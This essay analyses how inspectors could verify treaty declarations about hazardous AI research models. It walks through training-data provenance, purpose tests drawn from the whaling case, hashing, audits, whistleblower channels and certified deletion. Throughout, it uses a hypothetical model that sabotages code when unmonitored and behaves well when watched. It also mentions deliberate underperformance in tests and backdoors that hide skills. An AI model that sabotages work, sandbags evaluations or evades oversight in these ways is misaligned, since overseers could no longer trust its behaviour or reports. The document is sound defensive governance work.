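Even if inspectors repeat the whole training run and get the declared hash, the laboratory could have lied about who or what wrote the conversations in the training data. This matters because a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits, even when the text seems unrelated to them. Inspectors can't rule out this effect, called subliminal learning, by reading the data.

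Baker and colleagues suggest three ways for a developer to show where its training data came from. The developer can point to the data's position in a large public dataset, name an outside supplier who can confirm the sale, or hand over the program that generated the data.

Laboratory A would use the third, because a model wrote its conversations. If it kept the prompts and random seeds, inspectors could have the same model regenerate 59 randomly chosen conversations and compare the text. By the same formula, they would have a 95% chance of noticing if 5% of the dataset came from somewhere else. This would take little compute, since the conversations total only about 30,000 tokens. If researchers edited the conversations by hand, the laboratory would have to keep the originals as well.

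Each method has a weakness. Baker and colleagues point out that someone could plant a message in a public dataset, bribe or pressure a supplier, or write a generating program that produces malicious data. Data written by the laboratory's own staff are even harder to check, because inspectors cannot reproduce them by re-running a program and would have to rely on drafts, dated records and interviews.

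### Data too dangerous to hand over

Some of the datasets would themselves be hazardous. For example, one made for a worst-case test in biology could help someone make a weapon. The inspectorate should not collect such data, just as it should not collect the weights, so it needs a way to check the data without receiving it.

Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer could give inspectors only hashes, and supply the data and weights inside an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such shared infrastructure "a tall order", but they were considering how to check that large data centres are not secretly training big models. A small fine-tuning run needs only one server, which could stay in the laboratory's building. Inspectors could supply the server, let the laboratory's engineers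 examine it, and seal it before anyone loads the data. The server would report the results of a few agreed tests and whether the hashes matched. Afterwards, the laboratory could destroy the disks while inspectors watched.

Baker and colleagues list several tests that could run on such a machine. It could compare the data's word frequencies with those of ordinary text, measure how well an existing model predicts the data, or use a trained model to search for dangerous material. These tests would probably detect a chemistry manual in a set of coding conversations. They would be less reliable if a laboratory disguised its data, for example by writing genetic sequences in a code of its own.

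Inspectors could also read a random sample of the conversations on a screen without taking copies. If 5% of the conversations were about something other than the declared subject, reading 59 would again give a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. Letting inspectors read the data seems reasonable for sabotaged code, where no single example is likely to be very dangerous, but it would be a mistake for pathogen data, because an inspector can remember a recipe.

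## Can a stated research purpose be checked?

Unlike its hash, base model and training data, a model's purpose depends on what people plan to do with it, and they can change their plans without changing the weights. If an employee of Laboratory A stopped using the specimen to test reviewers and used it to plant errors in another company's software, the file and its hash would stay the same.

Inspectors can therefore check whether the laboratory's conduct so far makes sense for its stated purpose, but they can't confirm the purpose itself the way they confirm a hash. International law already applies a similar test to chemicals, germs and whaling.

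### Types and quantities

Arms Control Law's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose rather than by substance. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for one of four permitted purposes: peaceful uses such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. The type and quantity must also fit that purpose. The convention applies this test in its limits on small facilities that make the most dangerous chemicals.

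The negotiators defined weapons this broadly so that the ban would cover future chemicals as well as known ones, according to the U.S. *Senate Executive Report 104-33*. A treaty on AI models would also need to cover future types, since any list of dangerous ones would soon be out of date.

Under the convention's purpose test, police may use tear gas, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare. The status of tear gas was still controversial enough that Chayes, Meselson and Smith had to argue in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that the test applied to it at all.

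The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar rule. It bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. It also covers weapons and equipment for delivering them, though the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* notes that most such items are designed in ways that allow other uses. Most hazardous models also allow other uses.

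The quantity of a chemical is good evidence of its purpose because a team testing gas masks needs far less nerve agent than an army does. The number of copies of a model is poor evidence because an attacker needs only one, and Laboratory A could copy the 140 GB merged file over a ten-gigabit network in about two minutes. The closest equivalent to quantity for a model is how much the laboratory runs it.

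### The whaling case

The most detailed legal test of a stated research purpose comes from the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The whaling convention lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales for scientific research, despite a moratorium on commercial whaling. Australia argued that Japan's whaling programme, JARPA II, did not qualify for this exception.

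The judges asked whether the design and implementation of Japan's programme were reasonable for achieving its stated objectives. They considered, among other things, how Japan had chosen its sample sizes, whether the catch matched them, what the research had produced, and whether the programme had an end date. They declined to define scientific research or to rule on whether Japan's research questions were worth asking.

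Japan's research plan set targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a season. The minke target was roughly twice the number in the last years of the previous programme. The minke catch fell from 853 in the first season to 103 in 2012–2013, and over seven seasons Japan caught 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan never revised the objectives or targets, although it said it could get meaningful results from the much smaller catch. The judges also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by using other methods. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could cite two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which related to the programme's objectives.

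The court ruled, by twelve votes to four, that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. It also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit the plan for review. The submitted plan contributed to Japan's loss because the judges could compare it with the catch.

The ruling is useful for AI because its test doesn't require anyone to establish officials' motives. Officials may have motives other than research, as long as the research objectives alone justify the programme's scale. Inspectors could apply this test to a company that studies sabotage partly to sell better monitoring software.

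In his dissent, Judge Yusuf argued that reviewing a research plan's design was a job for the whaling commission's scientific committee (International Court of Justice, 2014). He also thought it was odd to accept that the activities were scientific research but deny that they were for that purpose. His point about expertise seems right for AI, where a standing panel of researchers would understand an experiment better than most judges. A panel would also be faster, which matters because the case took almost four years and Laboratory A can retrain the specimen in 22 minutes.

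### "Sole purpose" in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets a stricter condition. Article 2(6), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Recital 25, on the AI Act Explorer website, adds that any other AI system remains subject to the Act even when used for research.

A single extra use could therefore end the exemption. If Laboratory A's security team used the specimen to check the company's own products, it would be hard to call research the model's sole purpose. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) says that a model used inside a company arguably falls under the Act unless it meets the sole-purpose condition, but he calls the question open. The law firm AKD reads the Act as exempting most internal use. Under either reading, inspectors have little to check because the Act has no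 register of exempt research models.

Once strangers can download a model, its maker's purpose is also a poor guide to how they will use it. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act's drafters didn't account for researchers who publish their work on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face.

The Act also exempts systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. A sabotage model could therefore be exempt if it was built either for research on sabotage or for a defence ministry to use. In a treaty on hazardous models, a research purpose should help justify keeping a model, but the model should have to be declared whatever its purpose.

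### Filing a protocol first

The judges in the whaling case needed a research plan to compare with the catch. Laboratory A could provide one by writing a short protocol before training. It would state the research question, why the laboratory chose a 70-billion-parameter model, how many trials it plans, who is involved and which systems the model may connect to. The laboratory could send the inspectorate a dated commitment to the protocol and reveal the text during an inspection.

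Research plans change, so the laboratory should be able to file dated amendments. Some hazardous models will be created by accident, in ways that nobody could have predicted in a protocol, as happened in the first cases of emergent misalignment. A laboratory that discovers such a model could have, say, a week to file a purpose. It would then have to explain why it is keeping the model rather than why it made it.

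### Is the model more capable than the study needs?

Laboratory A could have two legitimate reasons for using a 70-billion-parameter model. Smaller models may be poor at sabotage, and results from them may not apply to the models that companies use. Inspectors could test the first reason by asking for a pilot study with a smaller model. If reviewers miss the smaller model's sabotage just as often, the laboratory has a weaker case for keeping the large one. The second reason is harder to check, and it will often justify using a large model.

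They could also test for skills that the study doesn't need. The specimen should be good at hiding errors in code. If it is also much better than its base model at breaking into networks, the declared purpose doesn't explain why. This is probably the most useful purpose test because it examines the model itself, while the others rely mostly on the laboratory's records. But the two skills overlap, so training on sabotage might improve hacking by accident. A dishonest laboratory could also hide the hacking skill behind a backdoor.

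### Does the amount of use fit the experiment?

The protocol should say how many trials the study needs, and inspectors can check the figure. To estimate the share of sabotaged programs that reviewers catch, the laboratory needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

programs, where p is the expected share, E is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. With p = 0.5 and E = 0.05, n is about 385. If usage logs show that the specimen wrote 40,000 programs, the laboratory has some explaining to do. It might have tested four monitoring tools in five programming languages, but twenty such experiments would need only 7,700 programs.

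Too little use of a model can also be suspicious. With only 20 programs, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so the experiment could hardly answer the question it was meant to study. The International Court of Justice made a similar criticism of Japan's fin whale samples, which were too small by Japan's own calculations. In a laboratory, though, the cause may just be a cancelled project or poor statistics.

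Inspectors can also count the copies and match each one to an experiment. University B has the adapter, so the protocol should name a study there that uses it. Extra copies on a backup disk or a second server usually have an ordinary explanation, but twenty copies running at once would be harder to explain for a study that needs 385 programs.

### Do the people and results match?

Access logs show who loaded the model, when, and on which machine. Inspectors would compare them with the protocol and the six named users. An unlisted user from a team that attacks computer networks would be a warning sign, especially if the model was connected to a system outside the experiment. But that person might have been fixing a broken server or replacing someone who left mid-project, so the laboratory should record repairs and staff changes when they happen. Because the laboratory controls the logs, inspectors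 would want copies sent regularly to a machine where the laboratory can't edit them.

After a reasonable time, the study should have produced raw results and draft reports that inspectors could read. They could also repeat a few trials on the declared model. A lack of published papers is weak evidence against the stated purpose, because experiments fail and publishing a good paper on evading code review might help attackers. A laboratory with no results, notes or abandoned drafts after a year would have a much weaker case for keeping the model.

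These tests work best against a laboratory that declares one purpose and then pursues another. They work badly against one that does the declared research properly but also keeps the model for an attack, because its protocol and logs would be in order and it might also publish a good paper.

### Asking the researchers

Article IX of the MIRI draft treaty has measures aimed at people rather than files. Scher and colleagues designed them to check compliance with a ban on research that advances AI towards superintelligence, but inspectors could adapt them for hazardous research models.

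The United States and China would interview people who used to work on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields, and would track where these researchers work. Both countries would also place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories and projects that are hard to tell apart from banned research. The draft also requires each country to have a domestic agency that stays in touch with researchers, penalises violations and provides a secure way to report accidental discoveries.

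Scher and colleagues cite precedents for parts of this. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors may interview the operators of nuclear sites. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, helped keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs, which suggests that salaries can work alongside penalties.

The number of researchers to interview is manageable. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in reports on six leading AI models and got 2,708. Allowing for firms that publish no such lists, they estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical researchers. Interviewing each of them once a year would mean about 20 interviews a working day.

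Inspectors could question the specimen's six users separately about what they did with it and who asked them to. If each user had a 10% chance of giving away a hidden purpose, there would be a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) that at least one would do so. With sixty users, it would be over 99%. The 10% is invented, and the chances won't be independent if colleagues rehearse a story together, but the calculation shows why a small secret project is much easier to hide than a large one. Scher and colleagues also expect that small efforts might escape notice.

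The draft lets a researcher's home government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This protects the researcher from foreign interrogators, but few people would reveal a state programme with an official from that state in the room. The draft's separate protections for whistleblowers would matter more in such cases.

An embedded auditor would see ordinary work over many months, which is harder to stage than an interview. Employment records are less informative. They could show that someone who used the declared model had moved to a military cyber unit, but not why they moved or what they did there.

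Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers, but argue that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, and that narrow powers and multilateral controls would help. The first argument is much weaker for a treaty that only requires declarations, which wouldn't stop the race. Inspectors under such a treaty should probably limit interviews and tracking to the people named in declarations, and only while the laboratory holds the model and for a short period afterwards.

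### Do purpose labels invite abuse?

A laboratory can easily write "defensive research" on a form, and the label may then protect a model that would otherwise look like a weapon. Australia made a similar complaint about whaling in the International Court of Justice case *Whaling in the Antarctic*, accusing Japan of continuing commercial whaling under the "guise" of science. It quoted a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the aim was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan replied that Australia had taken such statements out of context, and that it had started the research because the moratorium on commercial whaling was based on a lack of data about whale stocks. By the time of the ruling, whalers with research permits had killed more than 10,000 minke whales over 26 years.

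On the other hand, a filed purpose gives inspectors a claim that later evidence can contradict. Japan's plan, for example, made it possible to see that a catch of 103 whales was about an eighth of what Japan had said its research required. A laboratory that declares no purpose can wait until inspectors find the model and then invent whichever purpose best fits the evidence.

The second argument is stronger, but only if the declared purpose is specific. "To test whether reviewers catch sabotaged code, using 385 programs and six staff, by June 2027" can turn out to be false in several ways. The inspectorate should reject "safety research" because it is too vague to be proved false. The laboratory should also have to justify keeping the model, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for toxic chemicals, so that missing records count against keeping it.

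Having to state a specific purpose also restricts a careful cheat to models that some believable experiment needs. In whaling, a limit like this would have saved thousands of animals, but it does less for AI, because a single well-justified copy may be enough for an attack. The rules that the specimen be encrypted, kept on a disconnected machine and deleted by a set date should therefore be just as strict when inspectors fully believe Laboratory A's account of why it made the model.

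## Do the declared artifacts match what is held, and is anything missing?

Inspectors who visit Laboratory A can examine the declared specimen to check whether the declaration is correct, since the laboratory has told them where it is. An undeclared model is harder to find because it could be a 0.4 GB file on any disk in that building or another one.

### Whose computer does the checking?

Inspectors need to control the computer that recomputes the hash, because a rigged one could copy the hash from the declaration without reading the file. But the laboratory worries that any computer the inspectors bring might keep a copy of the weights.

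Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, open design, examine the machines, and take a random sample of them apart. The inspectorate would supply, guard and operate the computers, while the laboratory would control what leaves the room. Laboratory staff would watch the screens, check that nobody walks out with a storage device, and block radio signals.

The sealed server proposed earlier for checking training data would be enough for research models. Scher and colleagues estimated that sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips for an eight-chip server would have cost about $250,000.

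### From the file to the running model

The inspectors connect the laboratory's disk to their server in read-only mode. At the disk speed in Kliukovkin's test, hashing the 140 GB merged copy takes about 20 minutes.

They can also check that the merged copy was made from the declared adapter. They download the public base model themselves, add the adapter's correction, and hash the result. If this hash matches the one declared for the merged copy, the two entries agree. The check works only if the laboratory recorded how it merged the files, because a difference in rounding would change the hash.

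The inspectors still need to know that the model answering their questions is the one they hashed. On their own server they can load it themselves. If the laboratory insists on using its own chips, it could hash the specimen and then run something harmless. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs agreed code, is meant to prevent this. A test would go as follows:

1. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer puts a private key inside it and publishes the matching public key.
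2. When the chip starts, it loads only approved system software, a feature that engineers call secure boot.
3. The laboratory sends its weights in encrypted form, and the inspectors do the same with their test questions. The chip decrypts both only for a test program that the two sides have read in advance.
4. The chip hashes the program and the weights, then runs the test.
5. It signs a report that contains both hashes, the results, and a random number that the inspectors have just chosen.

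The inspectors check the signature with the public key and compare the hash of the weights with the declaration. The random number shows that the report is new.

Neither side sees the other's material. The inspectors want to keep their questions secret because a laboratory that knew them could train the model to give reassuring answers. The laboratory wants the report to be short because a short report can't reveal much of the model. Twenty scores from 0 to 100 take up at most 140 bits, while the merged copy contains about 1.1 trillion bits.

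Companies already sell versions of this technology. Baker and colleagues list NVIDIA, Huawei and Google among the chip designers that have built or announced a version, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried some versions in a pilot with Anthropic.

### Could a state forge the report?

The signed report is worthless if someone extracts the chip's private key. A state that had the key could sign a report containing the declared hash while running any model it liked. The chips would be in the state's own buildings, where it would have plenty of time and equipment to attack them.

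Scher and Thiergart note that NVIDIA didn't design its version, Confidential Computing, to withstand advanced physical attacks. They add that AI chips haven't had enough real-world testing for anyone to be confident in their security. They wrote this in November 2024, but MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 restatement of their work, still warns that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state.

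Other security hardware has a mixed record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Under a US–Chinese agreement, Chinese inspectors would also have to believe that an American manufacturer had kept no copy of the key and built in no back door.

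Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, but usually not flaws in the hardware itself. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An inspectorate that tests only research models could avoid most of this cost by buying a few servers from suppliers it trusts and guarding them. For now, it should rely mainly on physical control of its own servers and treat a signed report as an extra check.

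### Does the model behave as described?

Suppose, using invented figures, that Laboratory A has declared that the specimen sabotages code in 60% of unmonitored tasks and 2% of monitored ones. Inspectors could test it on 385 tasks of each kind, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points at most. A result of 58% on the unmonitored tasks would fit the declaration, but 20% would not.

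A low result might not mean the description is false. The specimen behaves well when someone seems to be checking, so it may also behave well during an inspection. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers and models can deliberately underperform in tests. Inspectors should therefore repeat the laboratory's experiment, with its prompts and simulated workplace, as well as running their own tests.

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous skill is harder than showing that it has one. A specimen may fail a hacking test only because the inspectors prompted it badly. Scher and Thiergart say that a good evaluation may require fine-tuning the model or examining its internal workings, which takes much more access than sending it questions. Fine-tuning the specimen on hacking exercises would also create a new hazardous model, which the inspectors would have to delete before they left. MIRI says that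 AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A behaviour test can therefore give good evidence that the declared trait is real, but only weak evidence that the model has no others.

### Checking a long list

A large developer might declare 1,200 artifacts. Inspectors could hash all of them in 20 hours using 20 machines, even if every file were as large as the merged copy and took 20 minutes to hash.

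Behaviour tests take longer, so inspectors might test the 40 most dangerous models and a random sample of the other 1,160. If 58 of those 1,160 (5%) were misdescribed, a sample of 59 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one, by the formula used earlier for training segments. If only 12 were misdescribed, inspectors would need to test about 255 for the same chance. If only one was, they would need to test 1,102.

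Neither side should choose which models to test. The laboratory would pick models it knew would pass, and inspectors from a rival state might pick the ones their own laboratories wanted to learn about. The laboratory should first fix its list of declared models by giving the inspectorate the list's Merkle root. Each side then commits to a secret random number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which entries the inspectors test. The choice is fair as long as at least one of the numbers is random.

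However large the sample, it can't include a model that the laboratory left off the list.

### Six ways to look for what is missing

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification for checking compliance with an AI agreement. Three layers monitor chips, and three depend on people or intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues designed them for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, but the table applies them to a much smaller case, an undeclared model like the specimen.

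| Layer | What inspectors or states examine | Could it reveal an undeclared specimen? |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Signed records of the code and data that each chip used | Yes, if the training ran on a monitored chip with trustworthy records |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Perhaps, if the taps cover the connections inside a server |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and similar measurements | Very unlikely, because the run is too small |
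| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Yes, if someone who knows about the model comes forward |
| Interviews | Staff members' answers to agreed questions | Perhaps, if someone lets it slip or the accounts conflict |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and computer intrusion | Perhaps, if an agency already has a source there |

Baker and colleagues think only on-chip features and network taps might work for verifying small-scale use of a powerful model. Both show which code and data the chips handle, so inspectors might be able to confirm that a model never left a monitored group of chips. But neither is ready, because current chips may be hackable and the strongest taps would require new hardware around the chips.

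### What chip monitoring can see

The specimen's 22-minute fine-tuning run used 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 1/2,400 of the 10²² FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. It ran on eight H100 chips, so it took just under three chip-hours. A modest project on the scale that Baker and colleagues have in mind, with 2,000 chips running for 90 days, would take 4.3 million chip-hours.

Better sensors would not reveal an undeclared training run as small as the specimen's, because normal variation in a data centre's output would hide it. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's finding that its output while training Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours available each day, and 1% of that is 2,400 chip-hours, enough to train about 800 models like the specimen.

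Using the specimen takes even less computation. A model needs about 2 FLOP per weight to produce each token, so writing 385 programs of 1,000 tokens would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly 1/80 of the computation needed for the fine-tuning.

The MIRI draft treaty has stricter rules for declared chip sites. *Article VII* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) provides for continuous monitoring, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and repeating some of the declared work at the agency's own facility. If the agency still can't get enough assurance, the site must switch off its chips. Monitoring might reveal a small run at a declared site, especially if the site had to declare every job. But the article is meant to prevent prohibited activities such as large-scale training, and an eight-chip server is small enough to stay outside the system.

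Chip monitoring would work better for larger projects. Training the distilled 7-billion-weight model considered earlier would take 4.2 × 10²² FLOP and require approval under Scher and colleagues' proposal. Monitoring could also detect the training of a new frontier model, and perhaps thousands of copies of a hazardous model running for months. To find a small fine-tune, inspectors would usually need a person who knew about it, a record of it, or the file itself.

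### Asking people who might know

Large AI projects involve many people who could report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The specimen has six users. The managers who approved it, the engineers who run the server and the staff who handle backups might bring the total to fifteen. If each person has a 10% chance of revealing an undeclared model, the invented figure used for interviews in the previous section, the chance that at least one does so rises from 47% with six people to 79% with fifteen. These chances would be lower if the laboratory had chosen the people for their loyalty.

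A whistleblower has to be able to report without being noticed. Baker and colleagues propose that the laboratory regularly send relevant employees to an office guarded by the inspectorate. Every visit would last equally long, so nobody could identify a whistleblower by the length of the conversation.

They also describe a way to let employees check a secret declaration. The laboratory loads it onto a computer in a supervised room, and each employee reads the parts that concern their own work while representatives of both sides stay where they can't see the screen. The inspectorate takes only a hash of this copy and compares it with the hash of the declaration it received. This would suit a register of research models well, because an engineer could notice that last spring's hacking model was missing even if the inspectorate had never read the list.

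Paying whistleblowers might also help. Baker and colleagues report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded them about $600 million in 2023. Rewards can encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when inspectors can confirm the claim independently. Scher and Thiergart also mention asylum for whistleblowers, which would matter more than money to someone who reported a state programme.

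Interviews can reach people who would never volunteer information. Scher and Thiergart propose holding the interviews in neutral places, guaranteeing safety, and limiting the questions to compliance. They rated both interviews and whistleblower programmes highly feasible within a year, but expected it to take one to four years to develop a reliable check that a tested model is the one a developer trained or deployed.

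Staff reports would probably reveal more honest mistakes than deliberate omissions. If an engineer remembers a checkpoint missing from the declaration, the laboratory should have a short period to add it without penalty. Otherwise employees might keep quiet to protect colleagues who made the mistake.

### What can intelligence agencies add?

Intelligence agencies can investigate without the laboratory's permission. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

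However, AI research is hard to monitor this way. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that such one-sided methods are of limited use for checking computations, because states can't reliably learn what other states' computers are doing. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the files inside it. An intercepted message or a human source could identify a particular model, but the agency might refuse to share the evidence for fear of exposing its source, leaving the inspectorate with a tip it could not show to the accused state.

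### Searching the disks

In a storage audit, an agreed program reads the laboratory's disks, finds files that look like model weights, hashes them, and compares the hashes with the declarations and a list of public models. At the disk speed in Kliukovkin's test, reading 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) would take 2.7 years on one disk but about a day on a thousand disks read at once.

Most of the unmatched files would be ordinary checkpoints. A laboratory has thousands of these, and none would be on a list of hazardous models. The laboratory would therefore have to give the inspectorate the hashes of all its models or explain every unmatched file. Inspectors could test a random sample of the supposedly ordinary models on their sealed server.

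The audit also covers only the disks that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues base their system on chips because AI chips are specialised and take up a lot of space in data centres, but disks are small and have many other uses. Inspectors can search the storage in one building fairly thoroughly, but they can't do the same for a whole country.

Laboratories would object that a search for one hazardous model exposes everything else on their disks, including their best models, customers' data and perhaps military work. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency–security tradeoff, in which the openness needed to show compliance may make a state less secure.

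A program can read everything and report very little. It could run on a machine that never leaves the building and output only the number of unmatched files and an index number for each. Both sides would read the code first, but Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat who knows how a test works can prepare for it. They suggest keeping some details of verification secret, but laboratories are unlikely to let secret code read their most valuable weights.

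Inspectors could also search fewer disks. They might start with those used by the teams that make hazardous models and add a random selection of others, though this would lower the chance of finding a model kept somewhere unexpected. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors have less reason to go near military secrets.

These replies seem good enough for trade secrets, since companies already let outside auditors work under strict conditions. They are weaker for military laboratories, because a state could lose far more than a company from a hidden flaw in the scanning program. A state that feared such a flaw would probably refuse to let the program run.

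### Inspections at short notice

In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. Scher and colleagues list these visits as one way to locate undeclared chips. The MIRI draft treaty requires access within 24 hours and allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year per party. If a country had 200 possible sites and inspectors chose among them at random, each site would have a 10% chance of a visit each year. Inspectors would do better to save their visits for sites where information from a whistleblower, an interview or an intelligence agency gave them a reason to look.

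A laboratory could not easily move a data centre on a day's notice, but it could move or delete a file. The duty to preserve disks, backups and access logs should therefore begin as soon as the inspectorate makes its request. If the agreement places auditors inside high-risk laboratories, as the MIRI draft does, they could seal the relevant servers within minutes.

A site could still have an undeclared model after an inspection finds nothing. To take another invented example, suppose a tip makes it 50% likely that a site has such a model, and an inspection would find it 60% of the time if it were there. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that the site has the model is still 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. The inspectorate might reasonably ask for further interviews or a wider search, but it would have no basis for declaring a violation.

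A state might also refuse to let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make non-cooperation a violation in itself, so the inspectorate could act on the refusal without first proving that the model existed.

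## Can inspectors confirm who holds copies and that an artifact was deleted?

According to the specimen record, Laboratory A holds the adapter and the merged copy, University B holds the adapter, and both will delete their copies by 30 June 2027. University B can prove that it has the adapter by answering questions that nobody could answer without the file. Ordinary digital methods can't prove that it has deleted every copy, because someone may have left one on a memory stick.

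### Proving that a holder has the file

Inspectors could use the challenge described earlier, in which a holder hashes a fresh random number together with the file, but ask only for randomly chosen pieces of the adapter.

Inspectors need something to compare the answers with, but they shouldn't keep a copy of the weights. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues proposed a solution for people who store data on someone else's servers in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (2007). In a treaty version, inspectors would visit once and calculate a tag for each piece of the file, using numbers only they know. The university would store the tags beside the file.

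In a simplified version, suppose the file has two pieces, 4 and 6, and the inspectors' secrets are a multiplier of 7 and offsets of 3 and 5. The tags are 7 × 4 + 3 = 31 and 7 × 6 + 5 = 47. Months later, the inspectors send two random numbers, 2 and 3. The university uses them to combine the pieces (2 × 4 + 3 × 6 = 26) and the tags (2 × 31 + 3 × 47 = 203). The inspectors check that 7 × 26 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 5 = 203, which they can do without the pieces. The real scheme uses a different formula and far larger numbers, but its challenge and response are still only slightly more than 1,000 bits each.

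The test can check a random sample of blocks instead of the whole file. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a longer version of the work, shows mathematically that if a holder has lost 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks, checking 460 random blocks will reveal the loss more than 99% of the time.

A correct answer doesn't show where the file is. University B could forward the questions to Laboratory A, which has the same adapter, and pass back the replies. Inspectors who want to confirm that a site holds the file should therefore ask their questions there, with the network unplugged. They should also set a short deadline, since a holder that had deleted the specimen could retrain it in 22 minutes and then answer correctly.

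### Proving that a device is empty

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced a test of whether a device has erased its memory. The inspectors send the device as much random data as its memory can hold, and the device stores the data and sends it back. Nobody can compress random data, so a device that returns all of it has no room for anything else. If the device had secretly kept 100 bits of an old file, it would have to guess 100 of the random bits, with a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of getting them all right.

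The proof assumes that the inspectors know how much memory the device has, that nobody has altered the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help during the test. A laboratory could break the last condition by storing the random data on a second computer. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, use timing to prevent this. Their inspectors ask for random blocks and reject any answer slow enough to have come from a distant helper. This method would be difficult to use with AI servers because a solid-state disk takes roughly a tenth of a millisecond to find a block, long enough for a signal in optical fibre to reach a computer 10 kilometres away and return. Disconnecting the server would be safer.

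Most of this research concerns tiny devices. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) tested seven protocols on three microcontrollers, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory. Some of the slower devices took several seconds. The specimen's adapter alone is about 900 times larger than the 440-kilobyte memory. The paper also describes an earlier protocol that sends much less data but guarantees erasing only 1/32 of the memory. On a 10-terabyte disk, the remaining space could hold 69 merged copies.

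On large servers, an attacker can also move data between disks if inspectors wipe them one after another, according to Amodo's *Memory Wipes*, an analysis of Nvidia's GB200 systems. Inspectors would have to fill every disk and memory chip before asking questions, but some of the memory can't be wiped because it holds drivers and keys. At the disk speed used earlier for hashing, filling a 10-terabyte disk would take about a day.

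Bursuc, Gil-Pons and their co-authors also say that these protocols aren't meant to prevent advanced forensic recovery. For the few servers that hold research models, inspectors would do better to watch the laboratory shred the disks. Either method would clear only those devices, and any copy on a memory stick in a drawer would remain.

### Could physics certify a deletion?

*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) contrasts encrypted data with a locked safe. Returning the safe unopened shows that the holder has given up its contents, even if the key later becomes public. Returning an encrypted file doesn't show this, because the holder may have kept a copy.

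Quantum states can't in general be copied, so Broadbent and Islam store the message in quantum particles. The sender encodes a random bit in each particle in one of two ways, without telling the holder which. The bits encoded the first way hide the message. To delete it, the holder measures every particle the second way and reports the results, which the sender checks against the bits encoded that way. If those results are correct, the holder has almost certainly destroyed the bits that hide the message, so the decryption key can no longer recover it.

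*Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) lets the data's owner use an ordinary computer, although the server must still be a quantum one. The owner can check, without destroying the data, that nobody has stolen them. In this scheme and one in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026), anyone can verify the deletion certificate, so a rival state wouldn't have to trust the inspectorate's word.

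Laboratory A could encrypt the weights normally and store only the short key in quantum form, instead of all 140 GB. But it has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an ordinary computer then holds a file that someone can copy. Certified deletion might eventually suit an archive copy that nobody opens, but it wouldn't help with a model in daily use.

### Custody from creation

Since inspectors can't prove that no copy exists, they should try to control the artifact from the moment the laboratory makes it. Laboratory A could train the specimen on the sealed server described earlier, which would write the weights to disk only in encrypted form. Encrypted copies are useless without the key, so inspectors could worry less about nightly backups and concentrate on the key. But a typical key is only 32 bytes long, so someone could copy it onto a slip of paper.

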